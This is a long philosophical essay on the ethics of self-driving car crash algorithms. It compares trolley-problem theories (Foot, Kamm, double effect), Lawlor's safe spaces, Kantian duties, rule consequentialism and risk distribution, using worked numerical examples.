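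A car heading for two pedestrians will injure them if it goes on and a cyclist if it swerves. Foot's distinction implies that the car should hit the cyclist if it is in the tram driver's position. A theory that people often bring up against harm minimisation therefore leads to the same choice as harm minimisation in many crashes.

Foot was arguing against an older explanation, the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* summarises it as the view that a person may sometimes cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but may not cause an innocent person's death as a means to one. The tram driver does not need the man on the track to die, whereas the judge's plan fails unless his victim does. Under this doctrine, a car may swerve towards a cyclist to avoid a group of pedestrians, because the manoeuvre works just as well if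 the cyclist gets clear.

The doctrine of double effect is less clear about a car that scrapes along an occupied vehicle to slow down, because the collision is a means of slowing down but the injuries to the people inside are not. Foot saw the problem in a story about explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. If they blew him up with dynamite, they could hardly excuse it by saying that they intended only to blow him apart and not to kill him.

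She rejected the doctrine because of another case. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. The person on the pavement is in much the same position. Nobody aims at her death, so double effect does little to protect her.

### Which ways of killing are permissible

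Kamm thinks Foot gives the driver too much freedom, because whether he may kill one person instead of five depends on how that person comes to die. Suppose he can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that drops a man from a bridge into its path. He will still kill either five people or one, but pressing the button seems as wrong as taking the healthy man's organs.

Her Principle of Permissible Harm starts from the fact that turning the trolley away from the five does not first happen and then cause them to be free of it. The trolley's moving away simply *is* their being free of it, which Kamm calls the "noncausal flip side" of the turn. A bomb that knocks the trolley off course is different. It causes the trolley to move, and it is a "mere means" to the five people's safety. Kamm's rough version of the principle has two parts:

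- An act can be permissible if the lesser harm results from the greater good itself, from part of it, or from a means that has either of these as its flip side.
- An act is impermissible if a mere means to the greater good directly causes the lesser harm, or if it brings about a harm that is itself a mere means to that good.

She suggests that permitted acts substitute one person for others as the victim, while forbidden acts subordinate that person to the others.

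A car that steers away from five pedestrians and hits a cyclist is like the turned trolley, so the principle can allow it. The principle would forbid sending a second self-driving car to push the first one aside if the second car ran over the cyclist on the way. It would also seem to forbid using the occupied vehicle as a brake. But the cyclist could object that her protection shouldn't depend on which of the two cars hits her.

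Kamm herself has doubts about the principle. In one of her cases, a tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley, as it turns away, happens to press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley seems permissible even though it kills someone, but the principle as stated rules it out, because the trolley's moving away does not by itself make the five safe. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to program the principle into a car, because real traffic often contains more than one danger at a time.

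### Why a bargain leads back to harm minimisation

Gogoll and Müller's case for harm-minimising cars, which appeals to each person's own interest, is contractarian: it justifies a rule by showing that self-interested people would agree to it. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, reconstruct the steps. The social dilemma gives even selfish owners a reason to want a single compulsory setting. To choose it, each person assumes an equal chance of being in any of the N positions in a future crash:

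expected utility = Σᵢ (1/N × Uᵢ) = (Σᵢ Uᵢ) / N

Uᵢ is how well the person in position i fares. The last expression is the average, so a selfish person who maximises it arrives at a utilitarian rule. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning to argue for a utilitarian distribution of resources.

Hübner and White object that the formula doesn't account for how a person came to be in danger. A customer in a roadside café occupies one of the N positions, just like a passenger in the car. Gogoll and Müller ask in a footnote whether the people affected include pedestrians as well as motorists, but their method gives them no principled way to leave anyone out.

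The same reasoning supports a scheme that hardly anyone would accept. John Harris imagined a "survival lottery" in 1975. Whenever one person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer picks a healthy citizen at random, and doctors kill that citizen for the organs. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, so everyone has a selfish reason to join.

This objection is strong against a bargain in which everyone is equally likely to end up in any position. It is weaker against contractarianism in general, which Hübner and White also reject, because people who keep to the pavement and cross with care do not face equal odds and could insist on a rule that protects people on the pavement.

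Hübner and White would minimise harm only among people already involved in a danger, and would give special protection to those who are uninvolved. Foot had mentioned this possibility in a single sentence. Hübner and White offer two ways to decide who counts as involved.

In one approach, uninvolved people's right not to be killed (a negative right) outranks other people's right to be saved (a positive right). The uninvolved are those who would be unaffected if the car took no action. This ranking would stop a car from swerving into an occupied neighbouring lane.

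The other way uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that people's claims depend on their circumstances. In her example, a trolley threatens five workmen who knew the risk and received extra pay for it. The mayor has invited a picnicker onto the side track and promised that it was safe. If the mayor controls the switch, he should let the five die. On this reading, the uninvolved are people who can fairly expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the dangers of traffic. The café customer is uninvolved in this sense, but a cyclist in the next lane probably is not.

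Hübner and White do not choose between the two readings, which leaves the cyclist's position open. They also have no evidence that the public would favour either. They point out that in surveys like the Moral Machine, everyone at risk is already on the road or stepping onto it.

### Lawlor's argument against swerving

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put other people at risk. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a bystander in the trolley problem should turn the trolley, but uses a series of cases to argue that the car's situation is different.

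In the first case, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One runs, correctly judging that she can clear the approaching car's lane in time. Five follow too late and are in the car's path. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement. If the same numbers of people were on three trolley tracks, anyone willing to turn the trolley would have no reason to rule out the left-hand track. But swerving onto the pavement seems clearly wrong. Lawlor argues that this is because a pavement is a safe space, which cars must not enter even to save more lives.

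Someone might say instead that the five are to blame for their own danger, and blame does seem relevant. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports Kamm's later view that people in real crashes, unlike those in trolley cases, may differ in how morally liable they are to be harmed. Lawlor accepts that blame may matter but doubts that a car could take it into account. A car could rarely tell whether someone jumped, fell or was a child too young to blame. He also imagines a freak wind that blows two people off the pavement and into the road. They have done nothing wrong, but the car still should not mount the pavement to avoid them.

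Lawlor then turns to the swerve to the right, which would hit the first runner, who had got herself out of the way. If cars swerved to reduce casualties, the people who followed her would in effect get her killed. Lawlor says that she too is in a safe space, because people count as safe unless they are somewhere they should not be. This step is less secure than the one about the pavement. All six crossed at the same place, and the five are in the wrong mainly because a car was coming towards them. If being out of the car's path is enough to make a place safe, the rule against entering safe spaces presupposes that the car should not swerve.

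His next case gives a better reason. A motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light in front of a car while a cyclist is riding beside the car in a cycle lane. The car can brake and hit the motorcycle, or swerve and hit the cyclist. The motorcycle passenger is as innocent as the cyclist, so the choice between them cannot be based on blame. But traffic law gives each road user particular responsibilities. The motorcyclist was responsible for not endangering her passenger, and the car is responsible for staying out of an occupied cycle lane.

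Lawlor applies the same reasoning to protect the car's own passenger. Imagine that five pedestrians run in front of a car on a mountain road, and the car could avoid them by driving off a cliff. The passenger is lawfully in the car and has taken no risk, so Lawlor counts the inside of the car as a safe space too.

These protections limit what a car may do but do not oblige it to keep everyone safe. If another vehicle is veering towards people on the pavement, a self-driving car should not injure its own passenger by ramming that vehicle. Foot's distinction and Kamm's principle support the same conclusion, because the car would be injuring someone in order to bring aid.

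Finally, Lawlor considers the objection that his rule is irrational because more people would die under it. He replies that the rule lets people control their own risk by staying in safe places, which gives them a reason to be careful. He adds that the rule might even reduce deaths overall, though he offers no data and does not rest his case on this. His main reply is that a patient waiting for a transplant can rationally oppose killing a healthy person for organs, even if it would save the patient's own life.

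### Holding machines to duties of right

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* gives the law a larger role and proposes, on Kantian grounds, that a self-driving car should have only duties of right. Immanuel Kant distinguished these duties, which others may force a person to fulfil, from duties of virtue, which depend on motive. A court can make someone honour a contract, but it cannot control their motive for doing so. An action meets Kant's standard of right if it leaves room for everyone else's freedom under laws that bind everyone equally.

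The proposal is appealing partly because duties of right concern outward behaviour, so engineers can specify them more exactly and a machine can fulfil them without having motives. It also guards against machines that impose somebody's ethical ideals on the public. By the same reasoning, even if the heavy man in the footbridge case had an ethical duty to jump and save the five, nobody would have the right to make him.

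The tram driver's case is harder, because he has a strict duty of right not to kill the one man and the same duty towards each of the five. Foot thought it obvious that he should kill fewer. Kantians reply that justice forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good, even when that good is avoiding five such violations. Nobody can rightfully enforce contradictory duties, so the law must change until the duties no longer conflict.

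For example, five people illegally cross an interstate highway in front of a car that cannot stop, and a motorcyclist is riding in the next lane. In a state where carmakers pay for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to hit the motorcyclist, since one death costs less to compensate than five. In a state where victims at fault receive nothing, the car will hit the five. Both rules are legitimate on this view. If no law covers the case, either choice is legal.

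The demand for equal freedom would rule out favouring executives over homeless people. But legislators could not use the proposal to decide between the motorcyclist and the five, which is the question Hübner, White and Lawlor were trying to answer.

### The three manoeuvres again

In the earlier example, braking in lane (A) gives the pedestrian a 6 per cent risk of death, steering part-way (B) gives the pedestrian, cyclist and passenger risks of 2, 3 and 2 per cent, and steering into the barrier (C) gives the passenger a risk of 8 per cent. If the pedestrian's risk under A were 7.5 per cent instead, B would have the lowest total risk, and the theories would lead to different choices.

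| View | Risk under A is 6% | Risk under A is 7.5% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | A | B | The lowest total decides. |
| Foot, with the car as tram driver | A | B | Every option injures someone, so the car should do the least injury. |
| Double effect | A | B is permissible | Nobody's injury is a means, and the benefit slightly outweighs the side effects. |
| Kamm's principle | A | B is permissible | The new risks come from the car's turning away from the pedestrian. |
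| Hübner and White, by rights | A | A | The cyclist and passenger would be safe if the car stayed in its lane. |
| Hübner and White, by claims | A | B | All three people are taking part in traffic. |
| Lawlor | A | A | B puts two people in safe spaces at real risk. |
| Duties of right | Whatever the law requires | Whatever the law requires | The duties conflict until the law settles them. |

These verdicts apply theories about deaths that are certain to small risks, which the theories' proponents mostly did not do. The two views that still support A at 7.5 per cent would also support it at 60 per cent, leaving one pedestrian more likely to die than not when the car could have divided a total risk of 7 per cent among three people. Defenders of rights accept outcomes like this in the hospital case, where five patients die. Whether they should accept them on the road depends on whether the cyclist's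 claim is as strong as the healthy man's.

### Whether a moving car can do nothing

The rights reading requires that doing nothing be an option for the car. Thomson doubted that drivers have this option. In her example, a car's brakes fail with five people ahead, and the driver can steer right and kill one person or left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, she says, he kills the five rather than letting them die. Woollard, in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, describes a car taking an injured passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The car must stop, even though its passenger will then die, because driving on would be doing harm. How far the idea of doing harm fits a machine with no driver is a separate question. If every path does harm, Foot's rule again requires minimising it.

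Hübner and White reply that the algorithm's designer is more like Thomson's bystander than the driver. That comparison is doubtful, because the designer helped to put the car on the road, whereas the bystander had nothing to do with the trolley. The designer is more like Kamm's driver, who is thrown from the trolley and lands beside a switch. If he does nothing, he will have killed the five, and Kamm thinks he is permitted to turn the trolley.

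Her own account supports a better reply. It holds that even a driver who will kill someone whatever he does must not press the button that drops a man from the bridge. Constraints on *how* to kill therefore still apply when every option kills someone, though Kamm's constraint would allow the car to swerve into the cyclist.

Lawlor avoids the difficulty by using the rules of the road. He treats a car's path as its lane, including the bends, so staying in lane while braking is the default even though the car is steering all the time. This baseline does not depend on what counts as an action, but it does not settle one important case. Lawlor lists pedestrian crossings among his safe spaces. If the pedestrian is on a crossing, the cyclist is in a cycle lane and the passenger is in the car, all three are where they should be, and every manoeuvre endangers someone in a safe space. Under his rule,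 the car should still brake in its lane, but the idea of safe spaces no longer explains why.

### Duties when every option carries some risk

An absolute duty never to endanger an uninvolved person would keep the car parked, since even passing a cyclist carries some risk. The duty needs a threshold, t:

choose the lowest expected harm among manoeuvres that put no uninvolved person at a risk above t

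If the cyclist and passenger count as uninvolved, a risk threshold of 1 per cent excludes B and C, while a threshold of 4 per cent allows B but still excludes C. Lawlor would allow only negligible risks. He does not give an exact threshold, but he considers 1 per cent far too high.

He tests this on a case adapted from Nyholm and Jilles Smids. A truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays on course, it has a 90 per cent chance of a collision that would give each passenger a 40 per cent chance of dying. Each passenger's overall risk of dying is therefore 36 per cent, which amounts to 1.8 expected deaths. If the car swerves, it has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10 per cent chance of dying, or 0.01 expected deaths. Lawlor says that the car should not swerve, even though staying on course leads to 180 times as many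 expected deaths.

Lawlor supports this with another hospital case. A surgeon could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent, with a 1 per cent chance of killing him. That would be wrong, and Lawlor thinks that anyone who would let the car swerve must explain the difference. One difference is that a surgeon may not do anything to a patient who has not agreed, whereas every passing car puts people on the pavement at some small risk without their consent. The surgeon's limit therefore cannot simply be applied to driving, though this doesn't show that a 1 per cent risk is acceptable.

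Hübner and White think constraints work better under uncertainty than harm minimisation does, because they depend less on calculating consequences. This is true of a ban on driving onto an occupied pavement, since the car only has to recognise the pavement and the people on it. But a rule with a threshold has much less of this advantage, because the car would have to estimate the same small probabilities as a harm-minimising car.

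The choice may seldom arise in a car that is working properly. Nyholm reports Rebecca Davnall's argument that if someone is already within such a car's braking distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. If she is right, a car that minimises harm and one that follows the duty not to swerve will usually make the same manoeuvre, though they would still act differently when the brakes fail.

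## The view that the rule should be judged, not the single act

Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, a paper from the 2019 We Robot conference, thinks a single crash is the wrong place to start when deciding how a self-driving car should behave, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". People who want the car to minimise harm and people who want it to respect rights both start there. They disagree about which manoeuvre is right, but both work that out first and then ask engineers for a car that makes it.

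Jaques criticizes the Moral Machine website. She accepts the common complaints that its dilemmas are rare and that a count of preferences can't settle what anyone ought to prefer. She adds that the site's labels mean very little. It ranks doctors at the top for social value and homeless people near the bottom, yet many homeless people are war veterans, and the doctor Larry Nassar molested hundreds of young gymnasts. She also argues that nobody could calculate a person's value to the world, since a kind young doctor might save the life of a man who becomes a second Hitler. Visitors who lack better information therefore rely on their biases, a claim the site's slider data on social status support.

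Better-designed dilemmas could avoid all of those faults, but her main objection would still apply. An answer that seems acceptable in one crash may be unacceptable as a rule for every car, and nobody can see that by looking at one crash. She wants designers to ask "what kind of world will I be creating if this is the rule".

### What people would do if they knew the rule

Most visitors to the Moral Machine preferred that cars spare children at the expense of the old. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where cars follow this rule. Children run about safely while the cars swerve around them and into older shoppers, who eventually can't go out at all. She thinks nobody could defend such a rule, since old people have as much right to buy groceries as anyone else.

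The car park example is exaggerated, because cars move slowly there and one that was working properly would stop for both the child and the pensioner. One can still object that every old person would carry a little extra risk on every trip because of their age, and would know it. But that objection is about equality and could also be made about a single crash, so the example does not show that rules need to be judged separately.

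Her next case is better evidence. She argues that cars should not mount the pavement to avoid people in the road, because it would then make sense for everybody to walk in the road. Lawlor reached the same verdict by treating the pavement as a safe space. Her argument, unlike Lawlor's, depends on how people would respond. If cars mounted the pavement only once in ten years, hardly anyone would move into the road, so her reason would no longer apply, though Lawlor's still would.

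Jaques rejects changing the rule to protect only pedestrians who cross legally. She argues that this policy amounts to "the death penalty for jaywalking", and that people don't deserve to die for small wrongs. She adds that traffic in Manhattan is so dense that people who never jaywalked might never get across.

That reply fits some rules better than others. If a car is designed to check whether a pedestrian is crossing legally and to take less care when she isn't, its makers have turned her offence into a reason for hitting her, which does resemble a penalty. A different car might brake as hard as it can for everybody and never swerve towards other people. It may still kill more jaywalkers than lawful pedestrians, because jaywalkers more often step out where the car doesn't expect them, but nobody has made their offence a reason for anything. Lawlor's rule is of this second kind, so the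 charge doesn't count against him.

Jaques admits that her cases leave a difficulty, because a rule that spares everyone in the road encourages people to walk there, while a rule that targets them is indefensible. She proposes that cities change the street by putting up guardrails where people should not cross, providing enough crossings in sensible places, and clearing the sightlines around them. Visitors to the Moral Machine cannot consider these options. For the collisions that still happen, she suggests leaving the result to chance, since by then the people at risk differ only in their luck and it seems unfair to legislate who is harmed.

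A carmaker can't install guardrails, and its cars need some policy for the streets as they are. But it can make its cars slow down beside a parked van, which is the same sort of option. To that extent, Jaques is right that forcing a choice between two victims hides decisions that people still have time to make.

### Fair transactions with an unfair result

Jaques takes her general principle from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson's *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* discusses Miranda Fricker's work on injustice in how people treat one another as sources of knowledge, but its point applies more widely. Even if a series of transactions starts from a just position and each one is fair, their cumulative effect can be disastrous. Societies therefore need standards for the whole system of rules as well as for each exchange.

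A driver who turns down a side street to save a minute wrongs nobody. If the same routing software sends ten thousand cars down that street, each trip is as innocent as that driver's, but the children at the school there have to live with traffic that nobody decided to impose on them.

Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, agreed with Anderson about structural remedies but added that they work only if individuals also have the right attitudes and virtues. The same is presumably true of self-driving cars, since even a well-chosen policy needs engineers who will report when it is failing.

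### The judge and the legislator

The idea of judging the rule and not the act is much older than self-driving cars. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, used it to defend utilitarianism. He imagines a son asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank. When the son asks why people put others in jail, the father says it is to protect good people from bad ones. The father first answers as a judge would, looking back at what the prisoner did, and then as a legislator would, looking ahead to what the law will achieve. A utilitarian can therefore design the criminal law and still deny judges the power to sentence people by adding up benefits.

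Critics had objected that a utilitarian must approve of hanging an innocent man whenever it would deter enough crime. Rawls replies that somebody would need the authority to do it, and he invents an institution called "telishment" to show what that would involve. Its officials may frame an innocent person when they think society will benefit, with no obvious check on their power. Citizens who see a convict can't tell whether he is guilty, and they wonder whether they will be next. Rawls compares punishment to a system of prices, which can guide people only if they know the price before they buy.

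A carmaker is roughly like the legislator, and a car on the road is like the judge. If the car were allowed to injure a bystander whenever its own calculation favoured doing so, this would be uncomfortably close to telishment. Pedestrians would have no way of knowing what could get them hit.

Rawls treats promises in the same way. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that breaking it was best on the whole has not understood what a promise is. People who promise give up that defence so that others can make plans, although the practice may excuse them if keeping their word would have extremely bad consequences. Right of way works similarly. A pedestrian can step onto a crossing because the approaching car must stop, whether or not stopping is worthwhile in that case.

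He contrasts this with a "summary view", on which a rule merely summarizes how similar cases came out in the past, so anyone may set it aside and decide afresh. A driving policy that a network has learned from millions of human decisions looks rather like such a summary, leaving aside the doubts about training that Basl and Behrends raise in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. But cyclists can come to rely on a car's learned habit of giving them room as much as on a written rule, so a rule's origin doesn't settle what it does in use.

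### Choosing a rule by its results

Rule consequentialism turns the idea into a complete moral theory. Brad Hooker, its best-known current defender, reduces it to two claims in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*: people should select rules solely by their consequences, and those rules determine which acts are wrong. Act consequentialism, by contrast, tests each act by its own consequences. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the two theories as formulas. In simplified form:

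best act: a* = the action a with the highest E[v(c)]

best policy: π* = the policy π with the highest E[Σₜ γᵗ × v(sₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, v is the value of an outcome, and c stands for all the consequences of an act. In the formula for policies, sₜ₊₁ is the state of the world after step t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the distant future counts. Card and Smith point out that this formula closely resembles the problem that reinforcement learning solves. A developer who trains a driving policy to earn the highest expected reward is already choosing a rule by its results.

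In the usual training, though, simulated pedestrians may react to what the car does but not to what they have heard about it. In Thornton's planner, the chance of reaching a new state, T(s′ | s, a), depends only on the present state and the action. To judge a public rule, one needs T(s′ | s, a, π), which also depends on the policy π, because people who know the policy may cross in different places, wear different equipment or buy different cars. A policy that performs best in the simulator may do badly once people have learned about it.

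Rule consequentialists have had to make much the same correction. Hooker explains that early versions of the theory ranked rules by what would happen if people complied with them. Later versions rank them by what would happen if people accepted them, or if society taught them to everyone. This takes into account the incentives that rules give people and the assurance they provide about what others will do. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker argues that people need firmer assurance against attack than they would get from knowing that everyone else was trying to do the most good on each occasion.

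### The motorcyclist's helmet

The standard example of an incentive effect comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet is less likely to kill anyone. But, as Reason's *Applied Philosophy* put it, if every manufacturer adopts the rule of hitting the rider with the helmet, motorcyclists have a reason not to wear helmets.

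Invented numbers show how the two effects compare. Suppose there are 100 such forced choices a year, and a collision kills 2 per cent of riders with helmets and 5 per cent of those without. Motorcyclists have another 1,000 crashes a year that involve no such choice but carry the same risks, and half of them wear helmets at first.

| What the cars do | Share wearing helmets | Deaths in forced choices | Deaths in other crashes | Total |
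|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50% | 3.5 | 35 | 38.5 |
| Hit the helmeted rider, before riders know | 50% | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Hit the helmeted rider, after riders know | 40% | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Hit the bareheaded rider, after riders know | 60% | 5 | 32 | 37 |

A rule of always hitting the helmeted rider saves 1.5 lives a year compared with choosing at random. If helmet use then falls by ten percentage points, 100 more of the riders in other crashes are without helmets, and 3 more of them die. The rule then causes a net 1.5 more deaths a year, even though it gives the better result in every forced choice.

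The break-even point is easy to find. Let F be the number of forced choices, N the number of other crashes, d the difference in risk that a helmet makes, and Δ the fall in helmet use. The rule saves F × d/2 lives and costs N × Δ × d. The d cancels, so the rule does more harm than good whenever

Δ > F / 2N

Here that is 5 percentage points. With ten forced choices a year instead of 100, it would be half a point.

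It is unclear whether riders would respond this strongly. Under the random rule, 11 riders a year die in the helmeted half and 27.5 in the bareheaded half. When cars target helmeted riders, 12 and 25 die. A helmet still more than halves a rider's risk, so anyone who cared only about survival would keep wearing one. The fall in helmet use would have to come from riders who were already nearly indifferent or who overestimated the danger from the cars. As forced choices become rarer, a smaller fall is enough to make the rule harmful, but riders also have less reason to change what they do. The example therefore proves that a rule can do better in every case and still do worse overall, but it doesn't show that this rule would.

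The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues are better evidence that people respond to rules, at least when they decide what to buy. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a working paper from the research network CESifo, treats the reluctance to buy harm-minimising cars as a trade-off for regulators. Minimising harm is efficient once a crash is unavoidable (*ex post*), but it may be inefficient beforehand (*ex ante*) if it keeps people out of cars that crash less often.

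One way to avoid bad incentives is to ignore who is wearing a helmet. In Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), participants preferred random chance to an informed decision about whom to hit. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) suggests braking and staying in lane as a simpler default for all trolley-like situations. Other road users could predict the car's behavior and adapt. An experiment in the same paper suggests that people would also judge this default more consistently. Participants rated swerving as much less acceptable if it ended in a collision, but their ratings of staying in lane hardly changed with the outcome.

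### The same rule in every car

Human drivers react to emergencies by instinct and in different ways, but a fleet of self-driving cars makes the same choice every time, so even a slight preference places a steady burden on one group. The 2015 book *Autonomes Fahren* compares software programmed to favor hitting one kind of vehicle to a "targeting algorithm". If cars aim for large vehicles because those vehicles absorb a collision better, a family that bought a large car for its children faces extra risk through no fault of its own.

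Repetition also makes a rule hard to hide. In the helmet example, a maker that cared only about the death toll would want to keep its rule secret, since the total is 37 before riders find out and 40 afterwards. But at 100 forced choices a year, the first ten would happen in about five weeks. If the car hit the helmeted rider in all ten, an investigator who compared the records would have good reason to suspect the rule, because the chance of that happening if cars chose at random is 1 in 1,024. Many rule consequentialists would forbid the secrecy anyway, under what Hooker describes as their "publicity condition", which requires that a moral code be suitable for everyone to know.

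The phrase "the same rule in every car" is ambiguous when cars can cooperate. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) restates the Mercedes executive's retracted statement about protecting occupants as a rule that no car may choose an action guaranteed to kill more of its own occupants than the unavoidable minimum. Suppose two Mercedes cars can coordinate, one carrying one passenger and the other two. If the rule applies to each car separately, neither may sacrifice its own occupants to save the other's. If it applies to their joint decision, the cars may let the one die to save the two, as in the trolley problem. The paper assumes that Mercedes meant each car separately.

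### The charge of rule worship

The classic attack on judging acts by rules comes from the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines a rule that gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases. He accuses someone who knows that the present case belongs to the other 1 per cent, and still obeys the rule, of "superstitious rule-worship". Smart compares this person with a sailor whose almanac is right 99 times in 100, and who steers by it even after working out the ship's position directly and getting a different answer.

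Suppose a self-driving car follows the rule that it must never mount the pavement. A child has fallen into the road, and the pavement is visibly empty. It would be absurd for the car to keep to the road and hit the child. The natural response is to improve the rule, so that it forbids mounting the pavement only when there are people on it or the sensors don't have a clear view of it.

Smart allows that the sailor should trust the almanac if the direct calculation is likely to go wrong, and this matters for cars. Suppose the rule is wrong in 1 emergency out of 100. The car's software recognises every real exception, but it also reports a false one in 2 per cent of the other 99 cases, for example because it mistakes a person for a signpost. In 100 emergencies it will report about three exceptions, about two of them false. A car that overrode the rule whenever its software reported an exception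 would usually be wrong, even though the software was right in 98 per cent of emergencies.

Smart also thinks that rules matter as evidence of what other people will do. In one of his examples, four utilitarian drivers approach a crossroads in a country without traffic rules. The best result is for one to go and three to stop, but none of them can rely on the others, so all four stop and are late. A priority rule would help them. Smart insists that even then, a sensible person would take the rule into account as a fact about other drivers, not as a reason to act in itself.

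This concession narrows the dispute considerably. Smart's most persuasive cases depend on secrecy, as when a man on a desert island promises his dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, and later gives it to a hospital. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it does not weaken people's trust in promises. A fleet cannot keep an exception secret in this way, because the exception is in the software of thousands of cars, where regulators can test for it and crashes will reveal it. An engineer who agrees with Smart must therefore count all the effects of releasing that software, including how people will respond when they learn what it does. That engineer will often release the same policy as one who agrees with Hooker.

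Smart and Hooker would still describe some crashes differently. If the best available policy makes a car brake in its lane when a swerve would have saved a life, Smart would say that the swerve was the right act, although it was right to build a car that didn't make it. Hooker would say that the car did what it should. Philosophers explain this difference by distinguishing a *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing acts. For someone writing the car's software, the more pressing question is which decision procedure to use.

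Hooker replies to the charge of rule worship that the best code would include a rule to prevent disaster, even by breaking other rules. This rule would apply only when a very large amount of good was at stake, so it would not permit a car to run over a bystander to produce slightly more good overall. He concedes that the boundary of a disaster may be vague, and reports Woollard's argument that this does not weaken the theory. The vagueness would be awkward for a programmer, who might have to choose a numerical threshold. David Copp answers the charge differently in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, treating rule consequentialism as a higher-level theory that can adjudicate between act consequentialism, deontology and other views. On that reading, someone could defend Lawlor's ban on entering safe spaces by the good it does when everybody can rely on it.

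### Whether the ideal rule collapses into case-by-case choice

Adding an exception to improve the rule about pavements leads to a further objection. The same reasoning supports an exception for every case where breaking the rule would do more good. With all those exceptions, the rule would recommend exactly what act consequentialism recommends, so judging rules would just be an indirect way of judging acts.

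Hooker replies that a code full of exceptions would be a bad one for people to follow. They would be tempted to find an exception whenever it suited them, others would trust them less, and the code would be hard to teach. In his example, a simple code would do *n* units of good once people accepted it, and a complicated one would do *n* + 5. Subtracting the burden of teaching, which is 1 unit for the simple code and 7 for the complicated one, leaves *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better overall.

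Much of this reply fails for machines. Once a developer has a policy that works in one car, copying it to the others takes almost no effort. With the burden of teaching removed, the complicated code comes out ahead by 5. A network can distinguish far more situations than any driver could memorise, and the car isn't tempted to cheat for its own benefit. An earlier version of Hooker's article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), lists four reasons why people should not calculate the best act each time: they often lack information, getting it takes time and effort, they make mistakes, and other people would stop trusting them. Better sensors and faster computers weaken the first three, though the false alarms in the pavement example show that mistakes will remain a problem for some time.

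The best answer to the collapse objection is that complicated rules affect other people. The cars can follow a rule with ten thousand exceptions, but pedestrians and cyclists can't predict a car whose behaviour depends on details they have never heard of. The burden of learning the rule, which Hooker's original argument placed on the person following it, falls on them instead. Temptation also remains, since every additional exception gives the manufacturer another chance to favour its own customers.

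This answer works only for features that people can notice and respond to, such as whether they are wearing a helmet or walking on the pavement. If a car brakes slightly earlier when its tyres are cold, nobody will change their behaviour because of it, and a rule with that exception is a better rule. For adjustments like these, the collapse is real but harmless. Philosophers also disagree about how much trust depends on firm rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harsanyi and others argued that trust would break down in a society of case-by-case maximisers, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. Argument alone can't establish the size of the effect on the road.

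### Who decides what counts as a good result

Anyone who chooses a rule by its results has to decide which results are good. Card and Smith conclude that no measure of value will be acceptable to everyone, and that the choice is "inherently contested and political". They observe that people can also disagree about what a policy will cause and how much the distant future matters. Adding up everyone's well-being doesn't avoid the problem, because two very different distributions can have the same total.

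In the last row of the helmet table, for example, cars always hit the bareheaded rider. This rule would kill more people in the forced choices than choosing at random, but if helmet use rose by ten points, total deaths would be 37, which is 1.5 fewer than under the random rule. It would also punish riders for not wearing a helmet by hitting them. Jaques would surely reject it, since she holds that nobody deserves to die in a traffic accident and that jaywalkers should not die for their offence. Her standard therefore can't be the death toll alone. She asks what "patterns of advantage and disadvantage" a rule would create, and she judges the car park by people's right to go to the shops. She still relies heavily on rights and fairness to evaluate whole policies, though these seemed to belong to theories about single acts.

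She does not say who should apply the standard. *Ethics of Self-driving Cars* (Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi, 2022) divides the decisions among three levels: national regulations, manufacturers' policies and buyers' moral attitudes. The helmet rule shows why the lower two levels can't be enough. The motorcyclists neither make nor buy the cars, so the car market gives them no say over a rule that could kill them.

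## The view that the task is to share out risk fairly

A rule that lowers the death toll can still leave motorcyclists, or any other group, in more danger than before. Some philosophers and engineers think the main moral question about self-driving cars is how to divide danger among people, which is called the risk distribution. A car seldom has to choose whom to hit, but each time it picks a speed, a following distance or a position in its lane, it makes injury slightly more likely for one person and slightly less likely for another.

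### Small shifts, many times over

A self-driving car passing a cyclist on a two-way road can move half a metre further out, which gives the cyclist more room but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose, using invented figures, that this cuts the chance of hitting the cyclist from 3 to 1 in ten million and raises the chance of hitting an oncoming vehicle from 1 to 2 in ten million. No passenger would notice either change, but a fleet that passes 100 million cyclists a year would hit 20 fewer cyclists and 10 more oncoming vehicles.

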